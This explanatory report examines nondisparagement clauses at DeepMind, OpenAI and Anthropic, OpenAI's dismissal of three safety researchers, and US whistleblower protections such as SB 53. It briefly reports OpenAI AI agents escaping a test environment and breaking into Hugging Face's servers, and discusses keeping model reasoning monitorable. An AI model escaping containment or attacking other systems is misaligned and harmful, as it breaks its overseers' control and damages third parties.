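There is no public count of the people who objected. Dozens joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the London staff whom a proposed union would represent at 1,200. If "dozens" means 60, that is 5 percent of them. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) noted that the number of staff with the lifelong clause is also unknown. Criticising a contract on the employer's own chat system takes courage, so the number who objected privately was probably larger.

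The protesters wanted Google to remove the clause from existing staff contracts. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires. The company also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and the spokesperson said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. As of 5 November, Google had not changed the existing contracts.

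Both concessions concern former staff. Google removed only the part of the clause that applies after employment ends, so an engineer who publicly criticises DeepMind while working there seems to face the same risk as before, even on a new contract. Staff who want to warn the public would still have to resign first, though many other employers would also object to public criticism from current staff.

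Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively. She named no source and quoted no confirmation from Google, and her article is sympathetic to the employees, so the claim is best treated as a lead. It is at least plausible, because the London staff are about to vote on the union and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers who are hard to replace.

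Liguori checked other companies' terms and told Steinhorn that no other frontier lab had such a restrictive clause. She may be right about current terms, but OpenAI's former clause lasted just as long, and Anthropic has admitted to nondisparagement terms in some of its non-US employment contracts. A search like hers can also cover only terms that have become public. The terms for AI staff at Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to be public, which is only weak evidence that they have no such clause, since OpenAI's arrangement stayed hidden for about five years.

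### How the three designs differ

| | OpenAI's exit release | Anthropic's severance agreement | DeepMind's UK employment contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance pay (some non-US staff: on being hired) | On being hired |
| Cost of refusing | Vested equity | Severance pay | The job offer |
| How long it lasts | For life | For life, by the account on LessWrong | For life |
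| Secret? | Yes | Yes, in at least some cases | Apparently not |
| Withdrawn for past signers? | Yes, except mutual clauses | For safety concerns; otherwise case by case | No, but Google says it won't enforce it against former staff |

OpenAI's nondisparagement clause put by far the most money at stake. Ines, the hypothetical engineer, would have risked losing $600,000 of vested equity by refusing to sign. If she earned $300,000 a year and Anthropic offered her three months' severance, refusing would cost her $75,000 that she didn't already own. At DeepMind, she would lose a job she hadn't started, and could probably find another.

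Employees sign DeepMind's nondisparagement clause on their first day, so it covers people who would turn down an exit agreement, and the company doesn't have to pay each of them for it. Liguori accepted the clause when she joined, before she knew about Project Nimbus, and it still bound her after she resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse OpenAI's release because the company presented it when he left, by which time he knew what he might want to criticise. Somebody who resigns from Anthropic in protest would not usually be offered a severance agreement.

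Google's clause is harder to enforce than OpenAI's, however. OpenAI could cancel a critic's units or exclude her from a tender offer without going to court. Google's shares are publicly traded, so Google lacks this leverage over a former employee and would probably have to sue her.

Secrecy affects whether staff can act together. At OpenAI, someone who had signed could not warn a colleague who was about to leave. DeepMind's staff could read and compare their own contracts, and Google's assurance came about two weeks after Liguori resigned. The clause had been in those contracts for years, but staff did not look until her resignation prompted them to. Those who had forgotten about the clause were presumably not staying silent because of it.

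### Clauses that a company promises not to enforce

It is unclear what harm the clause does if Google never enforces it against former staff. Liguori broke it publicly before she had any assurance that Google wouldn't enforce it, and Google does not appear to have sued her. She told Ette Media in *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". Google has told its UK staff that it won't enforce the clause, so it would look terrible if it did. UK law also limits what such clauses can forbid.

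One of the DeepMind employees who spoke to the Post said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair about the motive, since companies copy contract terms from templates, as Anthropic appears to have done. But somebody deciding whether to speak has to consider what the company could do, whatever its lawyers intended.

Suppose Ines has left DeepMind, and defending a lawsuit would cost her £200,000. The executive's assurance lowers her estimate of the chance of a suit from 5 percent to 1 percent, so her expected cost falls from £10,000 to £2,000. (These figures are invented.) She earns nothing by criticising DeepMind, so even £2,000 might be enough to keep her quiet. Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

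Assurances can also lapse when managers change, and a company can invoke an old clause after many years. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause in 2017. When her critical memoir came out in March 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to arbitration, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Her case is weak evidence of what Google would do, because she didn't work on AI and Meta had not promised not to enforce the clause, but it makes concern about enforcement far in the future more reasonable.

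A written release would solve most of this problem, and Google would give up almost nothing by issuing one if it has no plans to use the clause. OpenAI wrote to its former employees six days after Vox's first report. Amending current DeepMind employees' contracts might take longer, but Google could send former employees a one-page waiver. Though the delay might just be bureaucratic, the longer it lasts, the more it looks as if Google wants to keep the option of using the clause.

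The staff are right to want the change in writing, though the wording would matter too. Anthropic's promise covers safety concerns, and Liguori's complaint shows that people can disagree about what counts as one. She argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that works exactly as designed and that a military can use without restrictions. She sees this as clearly a safety concern, but a company lawyer might well call it a political one.

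## Confidentiality rules and the dismissal of safety researchers

Nondisparagement clauses matter most to people who have left a company or are about to. Current employees have the more ordinary worry of being fired for breaking confidentiality rules. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on that ground. They say they were doing their jobs, which for two of them included talking to outsiders about safety. OpenAI says they broke clear policies. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and by the end of the month neither side had published enough for an outsider to tell who was right.

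### How a confidentiality policy becomes a penalty

An NDA usually covers a company's secrets only in general terms. The company's confidentiality policy specifies details such as which files a team may open and which channels staff may use to send things outside. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, quoted OpenAI's first statement about the three researchers, which referred to its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Because such policies cover access, an employee can break them by reading something as well as by passing it on.

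The employer decides what counts as sensitive, and largely has to, because nobody else knows what a competitor could do with a given detail. But a lot of safety work involves details that nobody has classified yet. Suppose Ines's job includes answering questions from METR, an outside evaluator, and METR asks why a test score fell. The true answer involves a new training method, which is clearly a trade secret. Ines gives a vague answer without numbers, and her manager is happy with it. Three months later, a newspaper describes the training method. The security team reads her messages, and someone who has never dealt with METR, applying the same policy for a different purpose, decides that her answer was too specific.

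A loosely drawn rule also leaves managers a lot of choice about whom to punish. Say that 40 people at Ines's company talk to outside researchers, and a strict reader could find a violation in the messages of 30 of them. (These numbers are invented.) If the company picks any three of the 40 to investigate, the chance that all three are clean is

10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 ≈ 1.2 percent

So the company will find at least one violation almost 99 percent of the time, and finding one is very weak evidence of why it picked those three. It might have had an excellent reason, such as a leak on a subject only a handful of people knew about, or it might have wanted to get rid of them. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how the investigation began and what the company did about the other 27.

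A dismissed employee may not find out either. In California, as in nearly all of the US, most employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. The company doesn't have to show Ines the evidence or let her respond to it. If she sues, she can demand the investigation file in discovery, but that takes money and probably years.

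She can't easily clear her name in public because her NDA still applies. If she posted her message to METR online to show that it was harmless, she would be disclosing its contents to everyone. The company is also constrained, though less so, because it can't describe a leak in detail without spreading the information further. Both sides therefore speak in generalities, and people who already trusted one side continue to trust it.

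### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Korbak and Balesni also advocated keeping AI models "monitorable". Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. The three researchers had started a position paper across several companies that called this a fragile opportunity because developers could easily lose it. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but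 made its reasoning harder to see.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises later reporting by the Journal. In September, security staff summoned the researchers, asked them to unlock their own phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with him.

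An employee can presumably refuse when the security team asks to see her phone. But refusing during a leak investigation looks like guilt, and an employer that needs no reason to dismiss her can fire her for refusing. The search also exposes messages she received from people who never agreed to the company's rules.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he got no further details.

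### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the three OpenAI bodies that they said are responsible for overseeing safety. They gave a separate account of each dismissal.

Korbak's defence is that the rules were unfinished. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". By this account, he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood, and he needed close contact with the people outside OpenAI to build trust in a sensitive investigation.

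Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which required talking to them. He discussed this work with board members and top executives and believed senior people supported it. He checked in with his managers and, the letter adds, "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them".

Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without distinguishing them. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

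All three denied being the source for the article about Astra and said it had damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. That is a sensible reason to doubt they would have leaked it, though people do sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their cause. They had also heard a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

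Korbak and colleagues ended the letter by asking OpenAI to keep the promise Sam Altman made publicly on 12 September to embed outside safety auditors, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse for dropping METR. They also asked it to keep its models monitorable and to set written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess what was allowed.

OpenAI replied on X the next morning that it had parted ways with the three after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. It did not name the violations or link the dismissals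 to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

### Where the two accounts conflict

OpenAI's stated reason in all three cases is the handling of sensitive information. Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni communicated with outsiders about their work, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her.

The two sides disagree about whether the policies were clear, but they may be talking about different policies. Any employee would understand a rule against reading an executive's mail. If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI could truthfully say that she broke a clear rule, though dismissing her for it would still be very harsh. The rules for briefing METR about a swarm of escaped agents seem unlikely to have been clear, since they may well have been written as the investigation went along.

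OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about whether anything confidential left the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside. Balesni's own description makes that hard to settle. If he removed the sensitive details himself, he decided which details were sensitive, and most company policies don't let an employee make that decision. A good deal also depends on what he meant by checking in with his managers, which the letter leaves unclear. OpenAI's case against him looks weak if they saw the documents and approved them, but much stronger if they only knew in a general way that he was sharing things.

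It also does not mention Signal or Greenblatt. The reports about disappearing messages came out two weeks later, so the researchers may not have expected the subject to come up. Many people turn on disappearing messages for privacy and forget about the setting. But it also deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers, and a company facing government investigations has good reason to want its staff's work conversations preserved. On its own, the setting is weak evidence of a leak and somewhat better evidence that the researchers were careless about procedure.

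The most serious disagreement is about motive. The three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has repeatedly denied this. All three had pushed for measures that might slow the company down, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which a petition for pacing the frontier of AI development then popularised. But 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition, so holding such views can't by itself explain why the company singled out these three. Their close contact with outsiders might explain it, and so might an actual breach of the rules.

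OpenAI's vagueness counts slightly against it. It could say which rule each person broke without revealing any secret, and it apparently didn't do even that in writing for Korbak. But OpenAI had little to gain from the timing. It was already under heavy criticism over its agents, and it must have known that firing safety researchers who had investigated them would look very bad. Since it fired them anyway, it may well believe it has a real case. Neither consideration seems strong enough to settle the matter.

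### What nobody outside knows

OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, and press reports differ. Bloomberg, whose report Nolan cites, found that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal's summary refers to model designs. Most safety researchers would have limited interest in how OpenAI's computer systems fit together, although those details would be of great interest to a hacker. But someone worried about monitorability would want to talk to colleagues elsewhere about a design that hides a model's reasoning.

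There is also no public evidence that the information concerned a breach of OpenAI's safety commitments. Nolan pointed out that it might have had nothing to do with the agent incidents that the company had been slow to disclose. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, nevertheless wrote within days that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, said he had no firm opinion yet because he didn't know what the employees had shared or with whom. Bullock's was the better response to what people knew at the time. (Even a report of a real breach would probably have had no legal protection if it went only to an outside group.)

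On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. The last answer would help show whether OpenAI treats similar conduct consistently, although a fuller test would also include people who did the same things and kept their jobs.

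Such a letter is a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI could answer selectively. The lawmakers complained that it had done so before. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's written answer to an earlier letter from Casar, dated 31 August, didn't mention the warnings.

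California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who can compel answers, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models. The inquiry was not about personnel decisions, but it might reach some documents relevant to the dismissals because two of the three dismissed researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

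### An earlier dismissal over a shared document

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers.

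Aschenbrenner also said that the document wasn't the real reason for his dismissal. The blogger thezvi summarized Aschenbrenner's claims in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's cybersecurity terrible, and that the company reprimanded him for sending it to the board after a major security incident. He said the company then looked for a reason to fire him, and that somebody told him outright he would have kept his job without the memo. thezvi made his verdict conditional on these claims being true and complete. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal.

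If a manager really told him that, the leak was a pretext, and the company punished him for an internal complaint to the people best placed to act on it. But it is his word against OpenAI's. Like Balesni, he accepts that he gave outsiders a document but denies that it contained anything confidential. Two such disputes in two and a half years might mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against inconvenient researchers or, equally, that safety researchers, who tend to have close friends and former colleagues at other organisations, share more than the rules allow. Probably both happen to some degree.

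### Why a developer might be strict

OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. This is true, because their work requires such information. A team can't test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities without using it, or explain why its reasoning has become harder to read without knowing how the company built it. The same access would make a safety researcher a valuable source for a competitor or a foreign government.

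In an October 2026 case, prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with bugging an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he allegedly hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. These are only allegations, and nothing public connects him with the three researchers. If prosecutors are right, the danger of spying is real. A security team that has to deal with such cases is likely to be wary of disappearing messages.

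OpenAI also can't base its confidentiality policy on good intentions. If it let anyone share model designs with outsiders as long as they sincerely believed that doing so would help safety, a researcher who misjudged which details mattered, or how well the recipient's laptop was protected, would do as much damage as a careless one. Most critics of OpenAI's security would presumably object to such a policy too.

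All of this supports setting strict written rules in advance more than it supports applying strict rules retroactively to an investigation in which staff were supposed to talk to outsiders. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the Hugging Face breach. Greenblatt worked at Redwood, so the suspicious chats were with someone from an organisation OpenAI had itself invited. The invitation didn't mean Greenblatt could receive anything at any time, but it makes it easier to see how somebody could lose track of where the permission ended.

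### What outside evaluators may publish

Developers can reduce the problem by signing contracts that say in advance what an evaluator sees and what it may tell the public. The two biggest announcements of this kind came within about a month of the dispute. They use similar language and differ mostly in what the developer can remove from a report.

Anthropic described its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have employee-like access, with no Anthropic veto and redactions only in narrow categories. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a bit flattering, because bank examiners have a legal mandate, whereas METR has access by agreement with Anthropic, which could presumably withdraw it.

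In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's inclusion is good news for the dismissed researchers, who had feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its relationship with METR. They had also feared that OpenAI would narrow the evaluators' access, and whether it has done so depends on the scope agreed with each organisation.

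Suppose METR learns about the test that Ines's managers skipped and drafts this sentence:

> "The developer did not run its biology test on the final version; an earlier version had scored 71 percent."

If the developer can redact only a few categories fixed beforehand, such as dangerous biological detail, it might remove the score but would have a hard time removing the first half of the sentence. If it can redact anything confidential, it could remove the whole sentence, because information about which tests it ran is not public either. OpenAI may intend to use its right sparingly, but "confidential information" covers much more than "narrow categories".

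A delay can matter as much as a redaction. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, METR is ready to report a skipped test, and OpenAI asks for a 60-day delay. If METR agrees, the public would learn about the skipped test some six weeks after the model's release. There are decent reasons to ask for a delay, such as fixing a security hole before criminals hear of it, and OpenAI can only request one. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may find the request difficult to refuse.

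The agreed scope comes before either of these. An evaluator examining how a company monitors its agents has no particular reason to ask about biology tests, and an employee who brings them up may be going beyond what the company has authorised her to discuss. METR's right to publish doesn't give Ines a right to disclose information to METR, so if she exceeds her authorisation, she could lose her job even though METR keeps its right to publish.

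Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk freely to the embedded METR team, which partly addresses this because an employee there can point to the company's own words if a manager later objects. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and by his account he still didn't know how he was allowed to do it.

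## What the law protects when staff speak out

In the United States, contract, securities and labour law each limit what an AI company can put in its agreements and what it can punish, but no single whistleblower law covers every private employer. California's SB 53 has added further limits since January 2026. Most of these rules protect people who report to the authorities, and few help a former employee who only wants to criticise the company in public.

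### A new promise for equity already earned

OpenAI's 2024 release offered departing staff their vested units in return for a promise not to criticise the company. That promise was arguably unenforceable, because a party that only does what it already owes gives no consideration. If an employee had already earned her units, OpenAI gave her nothing new in exchange for her promise, so it doesn't bind her.

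Employers can often impose new terms on current staff because they could end the job at any time and many courts treat continued employment as what the employee receives in return for the new promise. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who is leaving.

OpenAI's best answer is that her right to the units was always conditional. Its equity rules let her keep them only if she signed a release that OpenAI found acceptable, so signing was arguably the last step in earning them. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI set up its companies, have some sympathy for such arguments. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold deferred payments from former partners who had competed with it, without asking whether the restriction was reasonable.

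But the agreement in that case spelled out the condition. OpenAI's equity rules mentioned only a general release, not a lifelong ban on criticism. Courts also expect a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. The case against the clause therefore looks stronger, though "acceptable to the Company" is broad enough that a judge might disagree. California's Labor Code offers another argument because it bars employers from making staff sign a release to get wages they are owed, but it is uncertain whether units like OpenAI's count as wages.

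A company can get round this argument for little or no money. Courts rarely ask whether an exchange was fair, so a $1,000 bonus, or the company's own promise not to disparage Ines, might be enough to support the clause. The argument is also weak against Anthropic's severance agreements, which offered new money, and against a clause that staff accept in return for a job, as at Google DeepMind. No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's clause. OpenAI released most people from it in 2024, and a private arbitrator would have heard any dispute.

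### Reports to the financial regulator

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The main exception is for information covered by a lawyer's duty to a client.

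*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule, even if the agreement is never enforced and silences nobody. It reports that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let staff report to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award.

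In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. According to their letter, which The Washington Post published, some of these agreements had no exemption for reports to the SEC, required OpenAI's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive whistleblower awards. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit papers.

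The complaint had some substance. OpenAI's 2024 release let Ines talk to government agencies, which weakens the complaint as it applies to that document. But the release also made her waive money from claims an agency brought on her behalf, much as Monolith's agreements had. No outcome seems to be public. The SEC investigates in private and may close a case without announcing it, so the lack of news is weak evidence that it found nothing.

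The rule is less useful for most safety concerns, because skipping a biology test is not in itself a securities violation. It could be part of one if the company sold shares while telling investors that every model had passed. Ines could then write to the SEC, and her NDA could not stop her. If the company fired her for it, she could sue under the federal law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this law protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so she would not have that claim if she had told only her manager before she was fired.

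### Labour law and severance agreements

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law, considered severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to staff it was laying off. The agreements banned staff from disparaging the hospital or revealing the terms. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), the decision makes it illegal to offer a non-supervisory employee a severance agreement with terms that broad, even if she never signs it.

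Before the Board changed the test, a judge had found the same agreements lawful. The Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* quotes his reasons: the agreements were voluntary, went only to people who had already lost their jobs, and "did not impact their previously accrued benefits". OpenAI's release did affect accrued benefits, so it might have failed even the older, more lenient test.

*McLaren Macomb* may soon be overruled. In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had told regional offices to enforce it broadly, but Perkins Coie (2026) notes that this didn't overrule the decision. The Board applied the precedent again in April 2026, finding a phone retailer's severance agreements illegal, though two members added that they were open to reconsidering it, according to an NLRB case summary (2026). By custom the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent,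 and Brightmine (2026) reports that Republicans gained a third seat on 17 August. Nine days later the general counsel asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, according to the law firm Benesch. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority has since reversed a different precedent, on workers who lose their temper during protests. *McLaren Macomb* apparently still stood in early December.

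Even if the decision is applied in full, it protects only some staff and some kinds of speech. Federal labour law protects staff who act together over pay and working conditions, but not supervisors, who probably include many senior AI researchers. It also does little to protect staff who attack their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets calling their station's programmes second-rate, because the leaflets didn't mention their labour dispute. Ines would be in much the same position if she called the company's four-page safety report a disgrace.

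Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including anything she reasonably believes to be unlawful. A nondisparagement clause that restricts what she can say about workplace conditions must state this exception. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have been the legal minimum, since a week without a public holiday contains five business days. This protection also depends on illegality, and a short safety report isn't illegal.

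### What SB 53 added

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who works on making the model cheaper to run probably doesn't, even if he reads the same internal messages. The definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention contractors or former staff.

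A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right. But the definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and it must happen in one of these ways:

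- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI criticised an earlier draft with a similar list because it probably would not have protected an employee who found that a model was very good at helping terrorists with conventional explosives. The final law lowers the threshold from 100 people to 50, but its list still omits explosives. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an employee who warned that OpenAI's agents might attack another company's servers would have been describing a cyberattack, which is on the list. But the law would have protected her only if she also had reason to expect deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

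The company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. It also may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that prevents her from telling them. Signing such a contract therefore breaks the law, even if the company never tries to use it.

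If the company fires her and she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case goes on, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

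The burden of proof is probably the most valuable part, because motive is usually the hardest thing to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because its list does not include harm to children from a chatbot unless the case also involves a breach of the transparency rules.

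Other staff have to rely on an older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. Because SB 53 turned breaches of a published framework into violations of law, an accountant who learned about the skipped biology test could now report it with the statute's protection, but he would have no protection if he reported a danger that broke no law.

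### Telling four people about the same danger

Suppose again that the biology test was skipped, and that the earlier version of the model gave expert-level help with making a pathogen. In March Ines gives the same facts to her manager, then the Attorney General, then METR, then a reporter.

SB 53 protects what an employee tells her manager, because the manager has authority over her, but it would not protect the same conversation with a friend in marketing.

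SB 53 also protects her report to the Attorney General, and her NDA can't prevent it. If she includes trade secrets, a 2016 federal statute gives her immunity as long as she discloses them in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she reported a danger without suspecting a violation, that immunity would not seem to apply, though SB 53 would still protect her from retaliation by the company. Her report is exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised annual summary of such reports.

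Her protection does not extend to telling METR, because METR is neither a government body nor her manager, though it may well be the recipient best able to judge whether the skipped test mattered. SB 53 would have covered her if she had gone to the federal government's own AI testers at the Commerce Department, because they are a federal authority. She would also be safer if the company had authorised her to tell METR. Telling the reporter is unprotected for the same reason as telling METR, even though she tried the official routes first.

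| Recipient | Breach of the published framework | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Breach of an internal policy, no law broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| METR | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The last two conversations can also damage her protection for the first two. Suppose the company fires her in April, and an email shows that her manager was furious about the report to the Attorney General. That might be enough to show that the report contributed to the firing. But the company can answer that it fires anyone who gives test results to a newspaper, and if it has done so twice before, it may persuade the court. If Ines had stopped after the Attorney General, the company would have needed another reason.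 A cautious lawyer would therefore tell her to stop there and wait, possibly for a long time, since SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to tell her anything.

### Broken promises that break no law

Ines's case is fairly easy because the company put its promise in its published framework. But the company writes that framework, and if it had promised to test new models "or rely on earlier results where changes are minor", her managers might not have broken it. A developer can also amend the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. If the company made a false public statement, it has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

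Many safety promises are not in a framework. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. If so, that was a serious breach of a public safety commitment, but an employee who reported it to the Attorney General today would have no clear protection under SB 53 unless she could connect it to the framework or to a catastrophic danger. The same limit would apply if she reported a breach of an unpublished rule that two people must approve each launch. It would also apply to a breach of a small developer's voluntary policy, because only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework.

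Some states give broader protection to warnings about dangers that break no law. LawAI describes an Illinois statute that covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as another exception. But most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, so many of the people with something to report have narrower protection.

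### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it would cover contractors as well as employees and override nondisclosure, nondisparagement and arbitration agreements. Legisletter's *S. 1792* adds that staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and that those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay.

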